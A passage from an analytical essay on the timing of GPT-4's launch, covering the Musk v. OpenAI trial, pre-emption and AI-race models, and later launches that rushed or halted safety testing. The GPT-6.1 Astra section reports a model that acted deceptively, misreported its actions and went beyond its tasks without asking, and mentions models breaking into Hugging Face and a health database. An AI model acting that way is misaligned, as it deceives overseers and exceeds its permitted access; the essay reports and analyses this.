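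### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor, xAI, sued the company in 2024, arguing that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had improperly turned a charity into a business. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in late April 2026, and Musk's lawyers used the dispute with the old board to attack Altman's honesty.

Murati was potentially their most damaging witness, since she had run OpenAI's technical work when GPT-4 launched. But she mainly described concerns about how Altman treated colleagues. She said he told different people opposite things, set executives against each other and undermined her in her job. She still wanted him to stay as chief executive, and when the board removed him she feared the company would fall apart. None of this suggests that she thought GPT-4 had been released too early. Her testimony about GPT-4 Turbo does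 involve a safety procedure, but alongside her other evidence it reads mainly as another example of Altman being untruthful.

thezvi had reached a similar conclusion about the directors a year before. He argued that they removed Altman for ordinary misconduct by a chief executive, and that Altman's allies had spread the idea of a revolt by people worried about AI safety. If he is right, historians of GPT-4's launch should be careful with the board dispute, because the people who complained most about Altman were not necessarily complaining about the pace of releases.

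Campbell came closer to that subject, testifying that OpenAI was very focused on research when she joined in 2021 and gradually became more focused on products. GPT-4 came out roughly in the middle of the three years she described. Under cross-examination, she agreed that OpenAI probably needed a great deal of money to reach its goals and that, in her "speculative opinion", its approach to safety was better than xAI's.

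OpenAI answered that there had been misunderstandings but no deceit. Altman said he had not been trying to deceive the board and felt bad about what had happened, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. When Musk's lawyer put the former directors' accusations to him, he spoke of a breakdown of trust and a big difference of opinion. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* quotes him as calling himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" and concludes that neither side offered a reassuring story about how AI companies govern themselves.

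Other defenders spoke from later experience. Zico Kolter, an AI safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in August 2024, told the court that about 200 people worked on safety at the company and that he had not seen it put profit ahead of safety. Two years before the trial, the directors Bret Taylor and Larry Summers had replied to similar criticism from Toner and McCauley. *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages* (Lazzaro, 2024) reports their statement that Altman had been "highly forthcoming" during six months of almost daily contact, which began after his return. All three may be right about the company they knew, but none was on the board in March 2023.

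The nine jurors began deliberating on the morning of Monday 18 May and took less than two hours to find for OpenAI. They decided that Musk had filed his suit after the legal time limits of two to three years had run out. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims. *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reports that Musk had sought $150 billion. He said he would appeal.

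The verdict is not evidence about GPT-4. Musk sued OpenAI for breach of a charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and Microsoft for aiding and abetting the breach. Nobody asked the jurors whether OpenAI had tested GPT-4 properly, whether Altman had misled the directors about the DSB, or why the launch fell on 14 March. The time limit decided the case, so the jurors did not have to settle whether OpenAI had broken its promises to Musk. The verdict therefore does not change how reliable the testimony is. The witnesses faced a penalty for lying under oath, but several had large interests in the outcome or old quarrels with Altman.

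Witnesses at the trial repeatedly mentioned Google, but in connection with much earlier events. Brockman testified that Musk left in 2018 because he thought OpenAI could no longer compete with Google. Microsoft's Kevin Scott said that Google's progress was one reason for Microsoft's early interest in OpenAI. Joshua Achiam, a long-serving employee, recalled telling Musk at a staff meeting in 2018 that racing towards AGI would be reckless, and Musk calling him a jackass in response. Colleagues later gave Achiam a trophy, which Dario Amodei presented. Four years later, a rumour about Amodei's own company, Anthropic, hurried OpenAI into releasing ChatGPT. Competition was plainly a constant subject at OpenAI, but the press reports of the trial do not seem to include any testimony that connects it to GPT-4's launch.

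That gap counts slightly against the simplest version of the competition explanation. Musk's lawyers wanted to show that OpenAI had put profit before safety, and one of the clearest examples they got from a witness was the India test, which the witness herself thought carried little risk. A message telling staff to cut GPT-4's testing short before Google opened Bard would have helped them far more, and reporters would very likely have reported it. But the case depended mainly on what OpenAI's founders had promised one another years earlier, so the lawyers may never have looked for why the company launched GPT-4 on 14 March.

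## What race models and simple probability say about a shared date

Neither the trial nor the reporting has produced a message explaining why OpenAI chose 14 March, which leaves the question of how much we can infer from the date alone. Since the early 1980s, economists have modelled how the threat of a rival changes when a company launches, and some of their results differ from what the talk of a race in March 2023 would suggest.

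### Why the threat of being second brings a launch forward

*Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) sets out the standard model of pre-emption. Two identical companies each choose when to adopt a new technology. Adoption is expensive at first but gets cheaper, so both have a reason to wait. But the first to adopt takes business from the other, and gains more than the other later gains by following. Each company sees immediately when its rival adopts, and neither can commit to a date in advance.

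*The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe, 2002) explains the result by working backwards. Suppose a company certain of going first would do best to adopt on 1 June. If it plans to wait until then, its rival does better by adopting on 31 May, which gives the first company a reason to choose 30 May, and so on. The undercutting stops at the earliest date T for which L(T) = F(T), where L is the leader's total profit, discounted over time, and F is the follower's. One company adopts at T, and the other adopts later, on the most profitable date for a second adopter. Adopting as early as T removes the whole advantage of leading, so both companies end up with the same profit. In an earlier model by Reinganum, the companies commit to dates at the start, and the leader adopts later than T and keeps its advantage.

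For GPT-4, the falling cost of adoption would correspond to the decline in flaws as testing removed them week by week. In this model, knowing that a rival could move can be enough to make a company hurry, even if it has heard nothing about the rival's plans. The lack of evidence that OpenAI knew about Claude's launch or Bard's opening therefore doesn't rule out pre-emption.

The model gives less support to reading the shared date as a sign of a race. With two companies, pre-emption leads them to launch on different dates. Fudenberg and Tirole found outcomes in which both adopt on the same day, but these arise when the gain from pre-emption is small, and the shared date is late. Smirnov and Wait (2013), in *Innovation in a generalized timing game*, note that there can be a range of such joint dates. With three or more companies, dates can also coincide in a race, if competition to be second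 is so intense that launching slightly earlier to be first isn't worth the extra cost. A shared date can therefore result from either a race or the companies' willingness to wait.

More rivals do not always mean an earlier launch. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler (2013), in *Competition, timing of entry and welfare in a preemption game*, showed that in a Cournot market, where companies compete by choosing how much to produce, adding competitors beyond the second does not make the first entry happen sooner. Chatbots are hardly a Cournot market, but the result is a reason not to infer pressure on OpenAI just from the number of companies with something to announce.

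The theory fits the launch of ChatGPT better than that of GPT-4. Each company in the model adopts only once, and OpenAI had already hurried to go first with ChatGPT. By March it was upgrading a product that led the market. Going second can also be an advantage. Hoppe describes models in which the follower learns from the leader's experience or arrives with a better product, and cites research on 50 markets in which almost half the pioneers failed. If OpenAI's managers saw Bard this way, they had less reason to worry that Google might open it a week or two before GPT-4 launched.

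### Racing by cutting precautions

In Fudenberg and Tirole's model, a company that adopts too early wastes only its own money. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which haste endangers everyone. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

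A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. When another team succeeds, the losers get 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, so at e = 1 losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own.

The calculation is simplest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of n teams lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But it adds a risk ε of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. These effects balance when s = µ/(en), or at complete safety if µ/(en) is above 1. The formulas for the three information cases give the following risks of disaster when µ is 2, so that luck and skill can matter twice as much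 as dropping every precaution.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More hostility between teams always makes the race more dangerous, and adding teams usually does too. Surprisingly, so does more knowledge of capabilities. When capabilities are public, the leading team chooses its safety level according to its lead over the second team, so it takes less care when a rival is close. In the other two cases, the leader doesn't know how close its rival is.

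This model cannot produce a launch date, because the teams choose a level of safety once and the model does not include time. If skipped precautions stand for skipped weeks of testing, the model implies that OpenAI would have tested less the closer it believed Google or Anthropic to be. But the first team in the model takes the whole prize, while in 2023 Google and Anthropic could still sell chatbots after GPT-4 came out, so the pressure on OpenAI should have been weaker than on a team in the model.

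### Whether rivals can hold each other back

Two recent papers reach a more hopeful conclusion about information. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out that Armstrong and his co-authors studied a static race, in which nobody can respond to anybody else. They instead model two companies that keep developing a dangerous technology until each decides to stop for good. If each company sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, because the first to stop knows its rival will notice and then want to stop too. If they find out slowly enough, they may race until disaster. These results are consistent with the earlier ones, because learning that a rival has stopped encourages restraint even though knowing how close it is can encourage haste.

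The second paper, Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), models companies that can pause and resume while safety research advances at a steady speed. The danger depends on how far the leading company's technology has got ahead of that research. Fudenberg and Koh compare racing at full speed with "pacing", in which the leader waits for safety research or its rival to catch up. When the danger is low, racing is stable but lasting joint restraint is not. Pacing replaces full-speed racing as the stable outcome when the danger is high, and at intermediate levels companies could settle into either. Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when companies can hide new capabilities until deployment, because a company can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

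In 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic both had hidden capabilities, in GPT-4 and Claude. Even if both companies held back out of sincere restraint, neither could count on the other to notice and delay too, so on this theory waiting in private does little to slow a race.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) disputes the idea that greater danger makes companies hold back. A simplified version of its argument considers a company that is sure somebody will launch soon. Suppose the chance of disaster is q whoever goes first, and every company loses D in a disaster. Going first is then worth (1 − q) × the winner's prize − qD, and letting the rival go first is worth (1 − q) × the loser's share − qD. The term qD is the same in both, so the company launches however large D is.

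In these models, the decision to launch depends on what the company expects its rival to do. Tan assumes that the race is under way and that the rival will launch whatever the company does. Fudenberg and Koh assume that the rival may slow down if the company does. For GPT-4, Tan's assumption seems too strong. Google's Bard was a weaker system, and nobody has shown that another company was about to release a model with the same capabilities and flaws. If OpenAI had waited until May, the public would probably not have faced GPT-4's particular risks until then, apart from those already present in Bing. The danger therefore depended on OpenAI's decision, though its leaders may have believed otherwise.

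### An invented example of waiting

In one of the models Hoppe describes, a company launches when the benefit of waiting longer has fallen to the cost of delay, which is the risk of being pre-empted plus the earnings it gives up. The example below applies this rule with invented numbers.

Suppose another week of testing is worth 30 units to a developer at first, and this value halves every 8 weeks as the remaining flaws become rarer. Suppose also that the developer would lose 100 units if a rival beat it. If the chance of being beaten is 2 per cent a week, each week of delay carries an expected loss of 2 units, and the developer launches when another week of testing is worth no more than that. It therefore waits 8 × log₂(30/2), or about 31 weeks.

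| Developer | Starting worth of a week's testing | Weekly chance of being beaten | Earnings lost per week | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly worried about rivals | 30 | 2% | 0 | About 31 weeks |
| Very worried about rivals | 30 | 20% | 0 | About 5 weeks |
| Twice as careful and twice as worried as the first | 60 | 4% | 0 | About 31 weeks |
| No rivals at all | 30 | 0% | 2 | About 31 weeks |

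The first, third and fourth developers launch in the same week for different reasons. The third values testing twice as much as the first but is under twice the competitive pressure, so the differences cancel out. The fourth has no competitors and launches only because it wants the income. An observer who knows only the length of the wait can't tell the three apart. GPT-4's actual wait between pretraining and launch was 28 to 32 weeks, and any of the three could represent OpenAI.

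In this example, competition and the value of testing jointly set the launch date, so neither can be singled out as the cause of the launch in week 31. It makes more sense to ask how far the date would move if one of them changed. For the developer in the first row, raising the weekly chance from 2 to 20 per cent brings the launch forward by 26 weeks.

A change of plan would therefore be much better evidence of motive than a date. A developer might put the weekly chance at only 1 per cent and plan to wait 39 weeks. Suppose that in week 27, news raises its estimate to 3 per cent. Another week of testing would now add about 2.9 units of value, but the expected loss from the delay would be 3, so it launches at once, 12 weeks early. Anyone who had seen the original plan would know that the developer launched early because of the news. OpenAI's reported plan to launch GPT-4 in "early 2023" is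 too vague to show such a change.

Economists can sometimes estimate how a rival affects timing by comparing many similar companies. Hoppe reports a study by Genesove of American daily newspapers that were deciding in the 1960s whether to buy offset printing presses. In towns where one of two papers had closed, the survivor was less likely to buy one, which suggests that having a rival sped up adoption. No such comparison is available for GPT-4, and nobody can observe when OpenAI would have launched it without Google or Anthropic. Even the direction of the effect is uncertain. In some of the models that Hoppe surveys, a company facing one rival waits longer than a monopolist would because it has less profit to lose by waiting.

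### How surprising the shared day was

The date might still be informative if three launches on one day were too unlikely to be chance. Suppose OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each independently picked one of 20 weekdays, or four working weeks, at random. Google would match OpenAI's day with probability 1 in 20, and so would Anthropic, so all three would coincide with probability 1 in 400. At least two would share a day with probability 14.5 per cent.

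The figure of 1 in 400 is for a coincidence that nobody had specified before 14 March. Commentators would also have remarked on the timing if GPT-4 had come out on the day of Baidu's presentation or Microsoft's. If six other companies had each made one announcement on a random working day in those four weeks, the chance of at least one falling on OpenAI's day would have been 1 − (19/20)⁶, or about 26 per cent. Six is an invented number, but not a high one for such a busy spring.

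The 20-day window is just as arbitrary, because anyone choosing it now already knows when the launches happened. The chance of all three falling on the same day is 1 in 100 with a window of two working weeks and 1 in 3,600 with a window of twelve.

Companies don't pick days at random either. The table near the start lists nine releases and announcements from ChatGPT to Bard's opening, and eight of them fell on a Tuesday, Wednesday or Thursday. If companies only ever used those three days, four weeks would offer 12 possible dates instead of 20. The chance of all three coinciding would rise to 1 in 144, and the chance that at least one of six other companies announced on OpenAI's day to about 41 per cent.

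A shared cause can raise the odds much further. Microsoft's Thursday event may have been such a cause for Google and OpenAI. If all three companies had wanted to announce before it, and had each picked a day at random from Monday to Wednesday, the probability of a shared date would have been 1 in 9. Anthropic had no known reason to care about Microsoft's event. If it chose from the full 20 days while Google and OpenAI chose from those three, the probability would be 1 in 60. In both cases, the dates could match without any of the companies reacting to another's launch.

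These figures alone do not give the probability that the shared date was an accident, because that also depends on how likely a shared date would have been if one company had been reacting to another. Pre-emption does not predict a shared date especially well. If OpenAI had known that Claude was coming on Tuesday and had wanted to be first, it would have had good reason to launch on Monday.

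## How later launches compare

Insiders have said more about some of OpenAI's many later model launches than about the GPT-4 launch. The useful questions about each later launch are whether OpenAI knew when a rival would act, whether it moved its own date, and whether it cut testing short to keep that date.

### GPT-4o and the week of testing

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a faster model that handled speech and images as well as text, on 13 May 2024. Google had already announced that its annual developer conference would open the next day. Schoon (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI confirms May 13 event for 'some ChatGPT and GPT-4 updates'* that OpenAI had scheduled its livestream exactly 24 hours before Google's keynote.

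OpenAI therefore knew Google's date and held its event one day earlier, which is consistent with an attempt to pre-empt Google. The matching hour is only weak evidence of this, because Californian technology companies normally hold events in mid-morning. OpenAI does not appear to have said that it chose the day because of Google.

The Washington Post later reported, citing three people familiar with the matter, that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressure to rush GPT-4o's testing to meet a May launch date set by the company's leaders. GPT-4o was the first big test of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules on catastrophic risk. Staff squeezed the safety tests into a single week, although some employees complained. Before the tests began, OpenAI had already invited employees to a launch party.

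A member of the preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, gave a more detailed account. The team realised in April that time would be short and agreed on a fallback plan with Murati and other leaders. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team held rehearsals and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the company's Safety Advisory Group that the group would have little time to review the results. The team member thought a week had been enough for the tests, but said the team's reaction afterwards was "Let's not do it again".

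OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, denied that the company had cut corners. She said it had tested the model extensively, inside and outside the company, and had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. She also promised more time for testing in future.

The fallback plan is the most revealing detail, because under it a bad test result would have changed which version OpenAI released but not the date. The party is weaker evidence, because companies plan celebrations in advance, and Braun had named GPT-4's launch week the day before OpenAI ran its last dated adversarial test. But GPT-4o's testers complained at the time that they were being rushed, and OpenAI's leaders kept the date. Nobody has reported that OpenAI moved the launch forward, so GPT-4o is a case of a fixed date putting pressure on testing. Google is a likely but unconfirmed reason for the date.

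Two former employees thought the problem went beyond one model. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on the risks of far more advanced AI, resigned days after GPT-4o launched and wrote that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". William Saunders, a research engineer, described a pattern of rushing safety work to meet shipping dates. He had resigned in February 2024, so he was presumably talking about launches before GPT-4o. Those could include GPT-4, but he did not name a model in the remark the Post quoted.

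### GPT-5.2 and Altman's "code red"

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, and it did very well in tests. On 1 December, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff, the phrase Google's managers had reportedly used about ChatGPT three years before. He wanted more people and computing power for ChatGPT and postponed other projects, including advertising. *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) relayed The Information's report on the memo. Altman also told staff that OpenAI would release a new reasoning model the following week, and that it beat Gemini 3 in internal tests.

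OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.2 later in December but brought it forward in response to Gemini 3, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI races Gemini 3 to the top with GPT‑5.2 drop this week*. 9to5Mac relayed a report by Tom Warren of The Verge that the new target was Tuesday 9 December. GPT-5.2 came out on Thursday 11 December, 29 days after GPT-5.1. The gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 had been 97 days.

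Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications business, disputed this account on launch day, telling reporters that GPT-5.2 was not a direct response to Gemini 3. She said the code red had helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". Other executives said some customers had been testing the model for several weeks. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, noted that this would mean OpenAI had finished it before the memo.

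The reports were only that OpenAI had released the model early. Simo's main argument, that the company could not build such a model in a week, is surely true but doesn't rule out an early release, because a model can take many months to build and still come out two weeks ahead of schedule. The customers' testing doesn't settle the matter either, since they may have had an earlier snapshot, as GPT-4's outside testers did.

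Her denial about the memo may still be literally correct. Altman could already name the release week when he wrote it, so OpenAI may have changed the plan in the two weeks between Gemini 3's release and the memo. The memo would then not have caused the change, though Gemini 3's release could have. Only unnamed sources have described the earlier plan, and they gave no exact day. If OpenAI had planned to launch before the end of December, it brought the date forward by at most 20 days.

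Warren added that OpenAI often shifts its planned dates because of development problems, server capacity, or rivals' announcements and leaks. By 2025, it was apparently normal for OpenAI to adjust a launch date with competitors in mind. But a moved date doesn't necessarily indicate rivalry, since development problems or server capacity could also explain it.

The reports about GPT-5.2 don't describe any test that OpenAI shortened or dropped, and Simo said the company releases models only when it is confident that staff have followed its safety protocols. If that is right, competition can move a launch by a week or two without affecting the testing.

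### The two launches of 5 February 2026

The closest parallel to 14 March 2023 came on 5 February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. ForkLog reported that the companies had planned to launch at the same time, and that Anthropic then moved its launch 15 minutes earlier.

Moving a launch forward by 15 minutes to get ahead of a rival resembles the undercutting in the standard model of pre-emption. A rival can clearly cause a company to move a launch, but a change this small is not evidence about safety, because no company would skip a test to gain so little time. Anthropic could have gained little more than the first headlines.

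It is harder to explain why both companies had picked the same time. OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex drops as Anthropic upgrades Claude* called the launches "synchronized" and mentioned that both companies were about to show rival advertisements during that Sunday's Super Bowl. The advertisements could have led both to choose the same week independently, just as Microsoft's Office event may have influenced both Google and OpenAI in 2023. Anthropic might have learned OpenAI's exact time from reporters both companies had briefed, but that is a guess.

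There is no report that Anthropic also moved its launch in 2023, although Claude probably came out shortly before GPT-4 then too.

Close pairs of launches had become common by 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, one week after Anthropic's latest model, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026). A one-week gap means little when both companies release models every couple of months. OpenAI gave paying subscribers access at once but kept GPT-5.5 out of its API until it had added more cybersecurity safeguards. It had earlier launched GPT-4 without image reading and GPT-4o without some multimedia features. A company that can leave out whatever isn't ready has less need to postpone a launch, so launching on time is weak evidence that everything was ready.

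### From six months of testing to a few days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). GPT-4's testers had about six months, while testers of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI was about to release, had only days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* quoted a current tester who called this reckless and thought OpenAI should be getting more cautious. The Financial Times' sources blamed the company's wish to keep up with Meta, Google and Musk's xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*.

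Windows Central relayed one source's claim that GPT-4's testers discovered some dangerous capabilities only after two months of work. Testers with a few days would probably have missed them. This is good evidence that GPT-4's long wait helped safety. The source had no wish to flatter OpenAI, and also accused the company of not prioritising public safety at all, but critics of the newer schedule had a reason to praise the older one.

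OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The point about automation is reasonable, because a company can rerun an existing test much faster than it can design a new one. OpenAI has also been releasing models in smaller steps, so testers can reuse more of what they learned from the previous model. Competition is therefore probably not the only reason the testing period shrank.

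Comparing six months with a few days is also complicated because GPT-4's six months covered a series of unfinished versions. If only tests of the released version count, GPT-4 got days or weeks as well. A former technical employee criticised OpenAI for testing checkpoints of its newer models instead of the released versions, and OpenAI answered that the two were almost identical.

OpenAI had committed to testing for misuse, such as help with biological weapons, by fine-tuning models, or training them further on a particular task, to see how dangerous they could become. The Financial Times also reported that the company had done this only with older, less capable models, a gap that faster testing can't explain. OpenAI said there was no agreed standard for such tests, and that it followed best practice and was open about its methods. ARC had not been able to fine-tune GPT-4 before its launch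 either.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, a launch that test results stopped

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but the Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved it after internal tests. The model had behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, misreported its actions in some tests, and gone beyond its assigned tasks without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and telling users about its work (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

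Jain said OpenAI had to weigh the model's persistence against the risk that it would carry on without permission or use outside tools unsafely. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* explained that OpenAI had made the model more persistent by reducing what it calls laziness, a tendency to slack off when a task gets difficult. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* added that the model had done worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which Jain did not identify. The news came a day before OpenAI's developer conference, an obvious occasion to present a new model.

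The readiness explanation lacks this kind of evidence for GPT-4. Here, OpenAI had planned to launch in a particular month and cancelled after its tests went badly, while it was still competing hard with Anthropic. Jain also said which kinds of behaviour had fallen short, although OpenAI does not seem to have published the score it required.

OpenAI was under pressure from more than the test results. Its models had broken into the developer platform Hugging Face in July, and another had accessed an Australian health database. Earlier in September, Altman had joined other industry leaders in calling for slower development. Releasing a model that OpenAI's tests had found more deceptive would have been very awkward that month.

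Shelving GPT-6.1 also did OpenAI fairly little harm, since it had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier and still had a new flagship to sell. In March 2023 it had only GPT-3.5 to offer subscribers, so postponing GPT-4 would have hurt it more. The 2026 decision is therefore limited evidence of how OpenAI would have responded if a red team had found something alarming in the first week of March 2023.

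OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) noted that this was days before Anthropic's stock market debut. OpenAI may have timed the release to draw attention away from Anthropic, but it had also just spent seven weeks strengthening its safeguards after failed tests, and it could simply have released the model when that work was done.

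### Written rules that mention rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI added a provision to its Preparedness Framework allowing it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would publicly acknowledge any adjustment.

In the same revision, OpenAI chose to address persuasion and manipulation mainly through its terms of use instead of testing for them before release. Fortune (2025) reported that Oren Etzioni, the former head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought this was a mistake and wondered whether OpenAI was just chasing revenue. An outside safety researcher, speaking anonymously, found the change reasonable because such risks are hard to measure before release.

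In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The pledge had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires as its models become more dangerous. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Under rules like these, the readiness and competition explanations can overlap. A company could honestly call a model ready because a rival had already released an equally dangerous one, even if the company's safeguards would have failed the previous year's standard. OpenAI has promised to acknowledge adjustments, so there should at least be a public record when this happens.

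OpenAI had no published rule of this kind in March 2023, so its leaders would not have had to disclose any such reasoning about GPT-4. The later rules are not evidence that they reasoned this way. Anthropic's policy on Claude had also depended on rivals' progress, but only in deciding how long to hold back a finished model. The newer rules allow a company to relax its safeguards or keep developing because of what rivals do.

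### How GPT-4 differs from the hurried launches

| Launch | Did the company know a rival's date? | Did a date move? | Was testing cut? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Yes, Google's conference | No report of a move | Reportedly squeezed into a week |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | Gemini 3 was already out | Reportedly brought forward; OpenAI disputes the cause | No report of cuts |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Probably, at least Anthropic | Anthropic's, by 15 minutes | No report of cuts |
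| GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October 2026 | Not known | OpenAI cancelled the launch | No, the tests stopped the launch |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Bard was coming, with no public date | No report of a move | More than six months of work, but little time with the final version |

The later cases make it hard to argue that AI companies ignore their rivals when they schedule launches. The evidence tends to be accounts of how the launch date was set. For GPT-5.2, reporters learned of an earlier plan, a rival's release and a new date, all within about three weeks. For GPT-4o, staff described complaints, a fallback plan and a date that their leaders would not move.

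In early 2023, comparable evidence came out about the launches of Bing and ChatGPT, so reporters with contacts at Microsoft and OpenAI were already looking for such stories. None of them published one about GPT-4's date, which is modest evidence against the idea that OpenAI chose it to pre-empt rivals. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI's staff had been free to talk, but in June 2024 current and former employees were still asking AI companies to release workers from confidentiality agreements so they could warn the public about risks.

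GPT-4's long wait before release also sets it apart from later launches. The people who complained to the Financial Times about rushed testing cited GPT-4 as an example of OpenAI testing properly, which suggests they didn't think it had been rushed in the same way. OpenAI could still have hurried at the end of the six months of testing, which would fit with ARC's lack of access to the final version.

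OpenAI's position had also changed by the later launches. In March 2023 it had the most popular chatbot and a model that Google could not yet match, while in December 2025 it was trying to catch up with Gemini 3. A company that has just lost its lead has more reason to bring a launch forward, so OpenAI probably reacted more strongly to competition in 2025 than it would have to Google or Anthropic when it launched GPT-4.
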